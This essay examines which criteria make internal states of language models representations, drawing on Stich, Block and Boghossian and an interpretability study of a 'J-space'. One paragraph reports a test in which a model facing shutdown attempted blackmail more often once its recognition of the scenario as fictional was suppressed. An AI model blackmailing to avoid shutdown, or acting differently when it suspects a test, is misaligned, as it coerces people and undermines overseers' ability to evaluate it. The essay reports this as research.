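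They also consider whether a message could work rationally by redirecting the model's attention. On the account they use, a shift of attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. So to show that a message works rationally in this way, we would already have to know that the model makes inferences.

The examples of training do little to support the conclusion. Training can change any transition that depends on a network's weights, including one that follows a formal rule, so we cannot infer from its success which kind of transition it changed. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the claim about chatting.

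That claim is doubtful. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgments, as well as standing beliefs, as thoughts. A message might produce a judgment that exists only in the model's activations and lasts only as long as the conversation. A person with severe amnesia may forget every conversation soon after it ends but can still change their mind during one because someone gave them a good reason. Fixed weights therefore don't rule this out for a model.

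If inference is a refined form of association, as it is on Buckner's account, a model could think entirely by association and still make inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that the boundary between association and inference may not be sharp, but their conclusion is much less striking without a sharp one.

### Evidence of rule-following

A more direct approach is to look for rules in the network. One sign of rule-following is variable binding, in which a system attaches a value to a symbol so that the same operation works for any value. Gottlieb and colleagues cite Gröndahl and colleagues (2023) as evidence that transformers don't do this, but Millière and Buckner describe later evidence that they can. Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to find the values of variables in simple programs. Given *a* = 7, *b* = *a* and *c* = *b*, such a model should output 7 for *c*.

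The transformer first relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular contents, but later developed a general method. Some of its attention heads passed information from one position to another along the chain of assignments, regardless of the program's variables and values. Wu and colleagues confirmed through interventions that the model relied on this method. The method is a clear case of content-independent computation. Whether it is also a bare inferential transition depends on whether the model's states have a language-like structure.

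That model learned from artificial programs, and the evidence from models trained on ordinary text is more mixed. Millière and Buckner cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who found a circuit that solves syllogisms regardless of their subject. When the logical conclusion conflicts with the model's knowledge of the world, that knowledge can override the circuit. People also find it harder to reason correctly about conclusions they don't believe, and on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a system can have a rule built into it and still make such errors. The overrides are therefore compatible with inference, and the circuit is evidence against the claim that all the model's transitions are associative.

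Mathematical proofs are another kind of evidence. Millière and Buckner cite Luong and Lockhart (2025) to show that models are increasingly good at advanced competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs. In 2026, models also produced proofs in formal languages, so a computer could check every step.

If a computer-checked proof establishes a new result, the model cannot simply have remembered it. Computer-checked proofs are strong evidence that a model has a capacity that involves inference. But the computer checks only the finished steps, not how the model arrived at them. A system could in principle suggest steps by association and keep those that the checker accepts.

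Gottlieb and colleagues reply to arguments from capacities like this one with an analogy to vision. Seeing involves inference, because many scenes could produce the same image on the retina and the visual system has to settle on one. Yet we attribute that inference to the person's early visual system rather than to the person. Similarly, a circuit in a language model might make inferences while the model itself only associates.

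This reply shows that part of a system can make inferences without the whole system making them, but it is harder to apply to a model than to a person. People have no access to the steps their early visual system takes and can report only what they see. When a model writes a proof, the steps are in the text. The model has access to this text, though the text may not record its actual reasoning.

A state can meet the evocation criterion by bringing about further states concerning its content, whether by association or by inference, and whether within a circuit or a whole system. These differences matter more for criteria that require inference, such as Stephen Stich's requirement that a belief be able to combine with almost any other to yield new conclusions.

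## Entering inference, report and deliberation

English speakers can tell at once that "the child seems sleeping" is ungrammatical, but few can say which rule it breaks. An internal state stores information about grammar, and hearing the sentence triggers further states about its grammar, so the stored information meets the evocation criterion. But it fails the deliberation criterion, which requires a state to be available to reasoning and report, because speakers cannot state the information, reason from it or weigh it in deciding what to do.

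### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

This criterion draws on work on belief. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) called psychological states "subdoxastic" if they help cause a person's beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. He argued that these states lack two features of beliefs.

One is access, meaning that people can ordinarily say what they believe when asked, and become aware of a belief when they turn their attention to its content. This is a claim about what would happen in normal conditions, so liars and paralyzed people still have beliefs. A repressed belief, as in psychoanalytic theory, also counts if the person could report it once nothing was blocking it.

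The other feature is inferential integration. If *B*(*p*) means that a person believes *p*, then for almost any *q*,

*B*(*p*) and *B*(if *p*, then *q*) tend to produce *B*(*q*)

Almost any belief can also lead to *B*(*p*) in the same way. People miss many valid inferences and draw some invalid ones, so integration depends on how many inferences can lead to and from a belief, not on how logical the person is.

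Stich applies the two features to three cases, beginning with grammar. Someone with no training in linguistics can learn from a few examples to label sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", and then label new ones consistently without being able to say how. Suppose for simplicity that the person's language system stores a rule *r*. The person lacks access to the rule, since people do not recognize the rules of their own grammar when they hear them stated. The rule also lacks integration. Suppose a linguist and an ordinary speaker both come to believe that if *r* is correct, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist, who believes *r*, will conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken, but the speaker, who only has *r* stored, will not.

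In the second case, the psychologist Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a pattern of random black and white dots, one to each eye. Identical copies looked flat. When Julesz shifted part of one copy sideways, that part seemed to float in front of or behind the rest. Neither pattern alone contained clues to depth, so the visual system must have measured the difference between the two images, known as binocular disparity. Viewers can report that some dots look nearer, but not the disparity, so the state that records it lacks access. It also lacks integration in both directions, since it leads only to a narrow range of beliefs, mostly about how far away things look, and probably no belief can produce it. If a trusted experimenter told viewers exactly where a dot fell on each retina, they would believe it, but the belief would not make them see depth.

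In the third, harder case, Eckhard Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but could not say why, and generally could not find any difference. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them, so the state that recorded pupil size does not clearly lack access. Stich replies that such a question would start a process that forms a new belief, rather than bring an old one to mind as asking for someone's mother's maiden name does. Before the question, the state lacks integration. If the earlobes had also been enlarged, a man who noticed only that change would be unlikely to conclude that several features had been enlarged.

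The same difficulty would arise in testing a language model. Suppose a signal in the model records that the subject of a sentence is plural. A researcher could add the instruction "if the subject was plural, answer in French" and see whether the model complies. Compliance alone would not show that the signal was integrated, because the model could work out the number again from the words of the sentence. The researcher would also have to change the signal without changing the text and check whether the language of the answer changed.

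### Harman's objection

Gilbert Harman's book *Thought* (1973) contains an argument that would erase the line between beliefs and subdoxastic states. Overlapping surfaces and changes in texture make it reasonable to conclude that one object is farther away than another, so Harman finds it natural to say that the perceiver infers the distance. He extends this all the way back to the stimulation of the retina. As Stich reconstructs it, the argument runs:

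1. Inference connects the states that lead from the retina to a belief about distance.
2. Inference connects only beliefs.
3. So all these states, including the retinal stimulations, are beliefs.

Stich thinks the first premise, that perception involves inference, is probably true, but that it depends on whether perception works like ordinary inference, not on whether the word "infer" sounds natural. He rejects the second premise, that inference connects only beliefs, because if inference reaches into early vision, it also connects states that are not beliefs. The disagreement is about more than words, because psychologists who called every state from the retina upward a belief would still need a new term for the states that people can report and reason from freely.

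Harman also struggles to say what the retinal beliefs are about. Most perceivers know nothing about their retinal nerves, so he denies that they have beliefs about retinal stimulation. He holds instead that the stimulations are the beliefs, and that perhaps no words can express their content. Stich answers that the trouble comes from calling them beliefs. Whatever sentence Harman chose to express the content, the perceiver could not report it or reason freely from it. A subdoxastic state can have an ordinary content, such as that one dot is displaced relative to another, without the perceiver believing it.

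### Access consciousness

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, adopted the idea of inferential integration and added the control of action and speech. A state is access-conscious if being in it makes a representation of its content "poised" for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action, and for the rational control of speech. The three conditions are jointly sufficient, but the speech condition is not necessary, because Block wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, reads "poised" as a kind of disposition, so a state can be access-conscious even when nothing is using it.

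Block illustrates the idea with blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field. If an experimenter flashes a vertical line there and asks them to guess whether it was vertical or horizontal, they are usually right. The information affects the guess, but the patient cannot reason from it until they hear their own answer and come to believe it. The visual state behind the guess carries information that later processing uses, so it meets the information and use criteria but not the deliberation criterion.

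The patient does say "vertical", so affecting speech is not enough for report. Because a language model's output is text, almost any internal state that affects the output affects the model's words, including a signal that only chooses between "is" and "are". Report also requires that the model can use the state's content to answer questions about it.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

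So far, reasoning has meant little more than moving from some contents to others. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) sets a higher standard. In one example, someone wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. They know that if it rained, the streets are wet, so they conclude that the streets are wet and choose their shoes accordingly. Boghossian counts this as an inference only if the person takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. He calls this the taking condition.

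Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, distinguishes inference from association. He gives the example of a depressive who always follows the thought "I am having so much fun" with the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The transition depends on what the two thoughts are about, but the first is not the person's reason for the second. In a real inference, the premises become the thinker's reason, the reason can be good or bad, and others can hold the thinker responsible for reasoning well or badly. By this standard, the visual system makes no inferences, and neither do computers, since we hold at most their designers, builders or users responsible. Boghossian does not deny that such systems compute, but he claims that their computations are not inference in the sense that matters to the theory of knowledge.

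The taking condition could make inference impossible in two ways. If taking *P* to support *Q* is a belief that itself needs an inference to justify it, that inference needs another taking, and so on without end. Using the taking also seems to require an inference, from "*P* supports *Q*" and "*P*" to "*Q*". Boghossian answers the first problem by saying that people simply have an intuition that the premises support the conclusion. He answers the second by comparing the taking to a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left, which guides the stroke without any inference.

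Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, doubts the comparison because the player must also believe that the ball is coming to the left. Moving from the intention and this belief to the stroke looks like an inference. Smithies also objects that the taking condition demands too much. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" seems to know by inference who is there, but has no concept of one claim supporting another. Wright (2012) also recommends dropping the condition.

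The toddler is a problem for a deliberation criterion that includes the taking condition. If a state must be available to reasoning of Boghossian's kind, the toddler's state does not even represent her father as being home. The criterion is more plausible with a weaker notion of reasoning. The choice of notion also affects how the criterion applies to language models. Millière and Buckner note that if models have no beliefs or intentions, accounts like Boghossian's immediately imply that they cannot reason, whatever researchers find inside them.

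### Early vision and tacit grammar

Even with a weaker notion of reasoning, the deliberation criterion excludes states that cognitive scientists rely on in their explanations. Vision scientists explain Julesz's result by saying that the visual system represents disparity and uses it to calculate depth. This explains why shifting the dots one way makes them appear closer and shifting them the other way makes them appear farther away. It also explains why viewers mistakenly see depth in two flat patterns. Chomsky similarly argued that children can learn a language from limited evidence because they have internal states that store grammatical information. If a state must meet the deliberation criterion to count as a representation, both explanations rely on representations that do not exist.

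Stich describes subdoxastic states as representing information, so he does not use access and integration in this way. On his account, a state represents *p* if it resembles the belief that *p* in some interesting respect, such as its usual causes or the inferences it enters into. How much resemblance is enough depends on the purpose of the research, with no fixed minimum. Belief is the prototype of representation, and the disparity state is a less typical case.

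One can instead accept the exclusion and say that early vision and tacit grammar are mere causal mechanisms. Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, defends this position with his Connection Principle, the principle that any unconscious state that is really about something must be accessible to consciousness in principle. Mental states represent things under particular aspects, so a person can want water without wanting H₂O, and Searle thinks we can understand how unconscious states do this only through their link to consciousness. Since no one could become aware of the rules that theories of vision and language describe, he concludes that the brain does not follow them. In his view, neural mechanisms produce a pattern of behavior that is useful to the organism. He compares this change in explanation to the one in evolutionary biology, when biologists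 stopped explaining useful traits by purposes.

Hobbs, in *Matter, Levels, and Consciousness*, replies that Searle's conclusion follows trivially if nothing exists but neurons and conscious experience, and that Searle never justifies leaving out a level in between. Fodor and Lepore say in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that Searle's only argument is that he can think of nothing except potential consciousness that would distinguish states that are really about something from states that only seem to be. Theories based on selection offer function as another way to distinguish them, so Searle's argument is incomplete unless those theories fail.

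It is also unclear how much Searle's alternative changes the explanation of depth. A list of which neurons fire does not explain why the shifted dots look nearer unless we add that the firing varies with disparity and that later stages use it to calculate depth. Searle can accept this as a description of what the mechanism does and still deny that a state with this role represents disparity. But scientists would still need a word for states that carry information, guide later processing and can mislead a viewer. Harman's widening of "belief" creates the same problem, except that it leaves the narrower class of states without a word.

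### Whose representation is it?

A proposal with fewer drawbacks counts subdoxastic states as representations and uses access and integration to decide which representations belong to the system as a whole. On this view, a viewer's visual system represents disparity, but the viewer represents only that some dots are nearer.

Philosophers often put this in terms of the personal and the subpersonal, a distinction Daniel Dennett introduced in 1969. Drayson explains in *The personal/subpersonal distinction* that psychologists had begun to break down capacities such as seeing depth into simpler ones, such as comparing inputs, and to attribute these to parts of a person. Critics called it a fallacy to describe parts in terms that fit only the whole, like calling a hydrogen atom wet because water is wet. Dennett replied that the parts behave enough like people for the terms to fit. Explaining an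 intelligent person by intelligent parts also need not go on forever if the parts at each stage are simpler than those before.

Drayson points out that Dennett distinguished two kinds of explanation, while Stich distinguished two kinds of state. The same belief can appear in an everyday explanation of what someone did and in a theory of their cognitive subsystems. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) likewise applies Dennett's distinction to descriptions, not to the things they describe. Many philosophers now use "subpersonal state" to mean a subdoxastic state, which can cause confusion. For the question of ownership, it is enough to call a representation personal if it belongs to the whole system and subpersonal if it belongs only to a part.

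The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science considers two things that might make a representation personal, conscious awareness and integration, and gives reasons to doubt that awareness is necessary. Someone can believe that oranges are not green without ever having thought about it, and the belief shows when they pass over the oranges while picking out green fruit. Most English speakers say "cute old purple house" and never "purple old cute house", without being aware of any rule.

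The second example shows that the proposal needs to specify which kind of integration it requires. Whatever information the speaker has stored about the order of adjectives reliably guides their speech, so it belongs to the speaker if integration means guiding behavior. But if integration means being able to combine with almost any belief, the information belongs only to the speaker's language system, as in the grammar case.

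Fred Dretske gives a reason to doubt that ownership requires much integration. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down to water with less oxygen, which is safer for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Dretske holds that an organism represents something if one of its subsystems has the function of indicating it and is in the corresponding state. The bacterium as a whole can therefore represent the direction of safe water. In Dretske's account, only belief requires an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly by learning.

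The ownership proposal is still useful in cases like the headline "AI knew the bridge was unsafe". If a signal in a model tracks the bridge's safety but affects only a few later components, we can reasonably say that part of the model represents the bridge as unsafe. Saying that the model itself does would be misleading unless it could also reason from the representation and report it. This distinction can apply even if the model is not a person in the ordinary sense. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some philosophers reserve the personal level for rational agents who can be held responsible, but most cognitive scientists use "person" in this context for any individual cognitive system, including an AI.

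### A functional role after all

A state has access and integration because of what it can do in the system, so both are functional roles. Block calls access consciousness "a functional notion". The deliberation criterion, which requires roles in thought, is therefore compatible with functional criteria. It resembles a demanding version of the use criterion that specifies which processes must be able to use the state. Only a few specialized processes use a disparity state, while almost every process of reasoning, planning and speech can use a belief. The difference may be one of degree, since Stich describes subdoxastic states as having a "comparatively limited range" of inferences.

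A state can meet the deliberation criterion without meeting the use criterion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and doesn't think about it again until a video about molluscs comes on several days later. Until then, the belief is available for reasoning and report, but nothing uses it. If representation requires actual use, Kai's belief is not a representation then, which is hard to accept. The deliberation criterion gives the better answer because it only requires the state to be available.

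The deliberation criterion is also incomplete, because being available for reasoning does not by itself explain what a state represents. A state can serve as a premise only if it already has a content, which is why Block's definition refers to "a representation of its content". Stich's test of integration also needs a content to put in place of *p* in "if *p*, then *q*". The criteria based on information, use and function could supply that content, or a theorist could use Lewis's technique to define all the states in the network together.

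### What consciousness and rational agency would add

A criterion that no functional role could satisfy might require what Block calls phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, such as what it is like to see red or to be in pain. He imagines a robot that is computationally identical to a person but has no experiences. Its states would have the same access and integration as the person's. Block thinks such a robot is conceivable but acknowledges that this is very controversial.

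He also describes a more modest case, superblindsight. Suppose a blindsight patient learned to prompt himself, so that the knowledge that there is an X in his blind field simply popped into his thoughts, as the solution to a problem sometimes does. He could reason from it, act on it and tell others, while insisting that he saw nothing. Apparently no such patient exists. But if representation requires experience, the visual state that gives him this knowledge represents nothing, even though it does everything we normally expect of a representation. It is hard to see what excluding it would help to explain. Researchers also couldn't use probes and interventions to determine whether a language model has representations unless they first had a theory of which functional or physical states produce experience.

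Rational agency is the other candidate. In quick inferences like the one about the wet streets, people are not aware of taking the premises to support the conclusion, so Boghossian says that they do so tacitly. Smithies argues that a tacit taking would have to be a dispositional belief, which might show when the thinker defends the inference against a challenge. This is another functional role, and researchers could look for it in a model by asking the model whether the premises support the conclusion, then testing whether changing its assessment changes what it concludes. But Smithies adds that a mere disposition cannot stop the regress as an intuition was supposed to, because a disposition, unlike an intuition, is not a conscious experience. The taking condition therefore seems to require either another functional role or, again, consciousness.

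Boghossian holds that an inference is something a thinker does and could have done differently, which is why we can blame people for reasoning badly. Smithies replies that toddlers and animals act for reasons, good and bad, although we don't hold them responsible because they can't reflect on their reasons and regulate themselves accordingly. If Smithies is right, a lack of responsibility doesn't show that a creature makes no inferences, and it is even weaker evidence that the creature represents nothing. A language model might therefore have states that it can reason from and report, even if no one could fairly blame it for a bad argument.

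## Testing intermediate activations

A language model that reads a Spanish passage can continue it in Spanish and can also name the language when asked, even if the passage never does. Both tasks depend on the same fact, but they may depend on different internal states. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic replaced an internal signal for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French but still continued it in Spanish.

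Stich's account of belief calls for this kind of test. Anthropic also invited three outside responses, which it published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The respondents all consider the research important but differ on how much it establishes.

### Global workspace theory

The research takes its questions from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialized processors that recognize faces, parse sentences or maintain posture without a person's awareness. A small part of their information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processors. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and combine it with other thoughts. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped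 develop the theory, add that the workspace has little capacity and that information enters it abruptly, which they call ignition. Activity from a stimulus at the threshold of awareness either spreads widely through the brain or quickly dies away.

Gurnee and colleagues asked whether a language model has a small set of states that play a similar role. They were looking for something like Block's access consciousness, which depends only on what a system can do with a state's content, and they took no position on whether models have experiences.

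### The Jacobian lens

They began with reportability, and looked for states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from an average:

*J*ₗ = E[ ∂*z*(*t*′) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*) ]

Here *h*ₗ(*t*) is the residual stream after layer *l* at position *t*, and *z*(*t*′) is the stream after the top layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in *z* would change if each number in *h* changed slightly. E is the average over positions and a thousand prompts.

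Averaging across prompts helps because a change can make a word more likely for reasons specific to one prompt. A direction that stands for spiders might make "eight" more likely when the prompt asks about legs. With most other prompts it would make "spider" more likely, so "spider" should dominate the average.

To read an activation, one multiplies it by *J*ₗ and then treats the result as if it came from the top layer:

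lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax( *W* · norm( *J*ₗ*h*ₗ ) )

The function norm rescales the vector, the matrix *W* converts it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readout is a list of tokens ranked by probability. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top token in several layers was "orange".

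Each row of the matrix *W* *J*ₗ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. Gurnee and colleagues call these directions J-lens vectors. These vectors outnumber the dimensions of the stream, so a weighted sum of enough of them could equal any activation. The J-space therefore includes only weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights.

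A two-dimensional example shows why the limit matters. Suppose there are three J-lens vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and only one may be used at a time. The J-space then consists of three rays from the origin. The closest point on these rays to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), so (3, 0) is its J-space component and (0, 1) is the remainder. With two vectors at a time, the J-space would cover the whole plane, so no activation would have a remainder. Gurnee and colleagues admit that their limit of 25 is somewhat arbitrary, but it is roughly the number of J-lens vectors they found active at once. In Sonnet 4.5, these vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

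The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they simply give the next token. The experiments therefore concentrate on the layers in between. The main intervention exchanges two concepts. If *cₛ* and *cₜ* are the amounts of the J-lens vectors *vₛ* and *vₜ* in an activation, the swap produces

*h*′ = *h* + (*cₜ* − *cₛ*)*vₛ* + (*cₛ* − *cₜ*)*vₜ*

An activation with 5 units of "soccer" and 1 unit of "rugby" ends up with 1 unit of "soccer" and 5 of "rugby". Everything outside those two directions stays the same.

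### Reports and unspoken steps

In the simplest experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. It named soccer before the swap and rugby after it. This proves little by itself, because the lens selects vectors for their effect on words.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore also derived concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space component, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder, then repeated the swaps with each part scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space components brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders. When the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values,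 swapping the remainders had no effect.

Most of the difference between the activations for two concepts evidently has little direct influence on the model's reports. The remainder doesn't necessarily have 93% of the information about rugby, though, because variance doesn't measure information.

The next experiments concern intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first. "Spider" appeared in the readout but in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer matching the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

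Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number. If the vector for "spider" simply overlapped with the one for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. When the researchers again built vectors without the lens, swapping the J-space components changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainders changed it in 28%. Swapping the remainders changed the answer in only 6% of trials when the J-space coordinates were held fixed, so most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space.

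Longer calculations gave similar results. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in successively later layers. In a rhyming couplet, Sonnet 4.5 planned to end a line with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in its activations before it wrote the line produced "the morning light", so the planned ending also affected the word before it.

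Nanda, who leads research on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind, found this evidence compelling and tried to replicate it on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The lens recovered unspoken concepts in Qwen too, and swaps had the expected effects on multilingual questions. But the experiments on rhyme and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the set-up or because the model was weaker. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors may be closely related. A model could then reach "Paris" by combining a general direction for Frenchness with one for capital cities, without first identifying the country. The replication makes it unlikely that the J-space is unique to Claude, but the evidence that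 one concept leads to another still comes mainly from Claude.

### One concept in many operations

Stich's inferential integration requires more than one successful inference, because a belief can combine with almost any other. Gurnee and colleagues tested something similar by making the same change to a model's intermediate activations for different questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent instead of France's.

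The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and a total of 192 trials. The swap made the expected answer the most likely one in 76 trials, or 40%. At double strength, it succeeded in 101. Swaps worked best for countries, whose J-lens vectors were already strongly active, and poorly for number words, whose vectors were weakly active. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number tokens don't match the states the model uses for those numbers.

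Sixteen questions cover far less than "almost any" belief, and the swap failed in most trials at normal strength. Still, the successes show that the model can use the state for "France" in several unrelated computations. No experiment on grammatical number showed this kind of reuse, and a signal that chooses between "is" and "are" may have only one use.

### The Spanish passage

The Spanish experiment compares uses that do and do not depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages that never named their own language, followed by various tasks. They then made the swap at the tokens of the question and left the passage untouched. With the Spanish passage, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" had these effects:

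| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | Yes | Yes |

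For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the passage. Across the eight passages, answers on the first four tasks changed with the swap almost every time, while answers on the last two were largely unaffected. The name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in every task. A probe would therefore have found the language information in every task, although only some tasks depended on it.

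The last row is the most surprising because the question is about the passage's languages, yet the model detected the French sentence even though the signal now marked the surrounding text as French too. So answering a question about language does not always require this signal. The model may be able to detect the change by comparing a sentence with its neighbors, without identifying either language.

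*J-Space*, an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, describes the result as evidence that the model can use the same fact by at least two routes. The experiment locates a state on only one of them. The passage still contained Spanish words, and attention could bring information from those words directly to where the continuation began. The continuation might depend on a single state for Spanish that the swap missed, or on hundreds of small cues such as articles and verb endings.

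### Counting characters

The second route is easier to see in a task where the relevant concept does not appear in the J-space. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track the length of the current line. Earlier research found that language models keep such a count internally. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven fixed-width passages and varied the task it had to perform on them.

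When the model only had to continue a passage, it broke the line in about the right place, but the readout contained no numbers. Swapping every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties made no difference. When asked how long the line was, the model answered 46, and the readout contained numbers at 20 positions in the prompt. The same swap changed the answer to 65. When asked for the number's first letter, the model answered "F" before the swap and "S" after it. The readout contained numbers at even more positions in this case, although the model never wrote one.

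Tests of grammar gave similar results. The model supplied an adjective where a gap called for one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the readout before the gap. It did appear when the model was asked what part of speech would come next.

Asking the model for the count seems to make it put the information from the state controlling the line breaks into a second state, which it can report. Stich interprets Hess's experiment on enlarged pupils in a similar way. The model's ability to report the count when asked therefore does not show that the state controlling the line breaks was already reportable before the question.

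### Removing the contents of the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens that the model was likely to write next, to avoid blocking its answers directly. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5's scores barely changed on classifying the sentiment of a text, judging whether a sentence was grammatical, finding an answer in a passage and taking a multiple-choice exam. But its scores on decoding a cipher, completing analogies, translating and writing sonnets fell well below those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

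Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks a model can still do without the J-space as automatic and the others as flexible. But performance also fell on general-knowledge questions without multiple-choice options, which seem to require little more than recall. The researchers say they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that "automatic" could be defined in language models as not needing it. That definition would make it trivially true that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. The Spanish and line-length experiments don't have this problem, because they compare particular tasks that depend on the same fact.

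In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout early on. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the vectors for words like these, it attempted blackmail in 13. This suggests that recognizing the scenario as artificial influenced the model's choice. Nanda warns that the removal also makes the model less likely to write such words in its reasoning, which could itself affect the decision.

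### Where the verdicts part

The five criteria can now be applied to both routes in the Spanish case.

| Criterion | "Spanish" in the J-space | Whatever keeps the continuation in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Met | Met |
| Use | Met for reports and inferences | Met for the continuation |
| Error | Depends on the theory of function | Depends on the theory of function |
| Evocation | Met | Met only on a loose reading |
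| Deliberation | Met, if reasoning need not involve reflection | Apparently not met |

The J-space signal meets the information criterion because it varies with the language of the passage. The other route must also carry this information, or the continuation would be in the wrong language. The second column is based on the assumption that one state, or a definite group of states, is responsible.

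Whether the model uses the signal depends on the task. "Spanish" is in the J-space while the model continues the passage, but the continuation does not rely on it. If use is relative to a task, as Harding holds, the signal represents the language in one task and not in the other. The result under the deliberation criterion varies less between tasks because the signal remains available, like Kai's belief about snails before the video on molluscs.

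The error criterion does not separate the two routes. After the swap, the J-space signal seems to misrepresent the passage, causing the model to answer wrongly. But calling this a mistake requires a standard of correctness, as does saying that an intervention repairs a mistake. Training could supply a standard for both routes, since it penalizes a model for switching to French in the middle of a Spanish text and for wrongly answering a question about the language.

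The two routes differ on evocation if the further states must concern the same thing. "Spanish" in the J-space leads to García Márquez and the peseta, which have to do with Spanish or Spain. The other route leads to more words in Spanish, but those words may be about something unrelated to the language, such as a fishing trip.

The two routes differ most clearly on the deliberation criterion. After the swap, the model says "French" and reasons from "French". Whatever keeps its continuation in Spanish does not correct this, and so fails the criterion. The state behind the line breaks also fails, since the model can break lines correctly without any number appearing in the J-space. The deliberation criterion therefore accepts only representations on the route the model uses to report and reason, while a criterion that requires only information and use accepts them on both routes. If access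 instead decides whose representation a state is, the model as a whole represents the passage as Spanish, and a part of it represents the length of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the line count to blindsight. The comparison fits the model's line breaks, but it fails when the model is asked about the line. The question brings the count into the J-space, whereas asking patients with blindsight what they see does not restore their sight.

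### Is report built into the method?

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that the lens measures little more than a disposition to report. If so, we should expect its vectors to affect reports, and Hoel thinks a role in reasoning and wide influence on later layers naturally accompany such a disposition. He adds that the logit lens, an older and simpler method that omits *J*ₗ, finds much of the same structure. He mainly objects to using such a measure to support claims about consciousness, but the objection also matters for claims about representation.

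The objection is strongest against the experiments on report. The lens picks out directions that tend to change what a model says, so the contrast between 59% and 5% is partly a product of the method. The objection is weaker against the experiments on inference. The lens selects the vector for "spider" because of its average effect on the word "spider", but the formula doesn't guarantee that swapping this vector will change the output from 8 to 6. It also doesn't explain why swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes some outputs but not others.

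Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, take a middle position. They accept that certain states in these models are available for reasoning and report, but distinguish this from two stronger claims. The first is that the states form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of such a stream but consider the evidence inconclusive. A method that looks for influential vectors could find many that share little besides their influence. The second claim is that the stream has the structure of a global workspace, which would require separate modules to receive its broadcasts. They note that the research does not establish that such modules exist.

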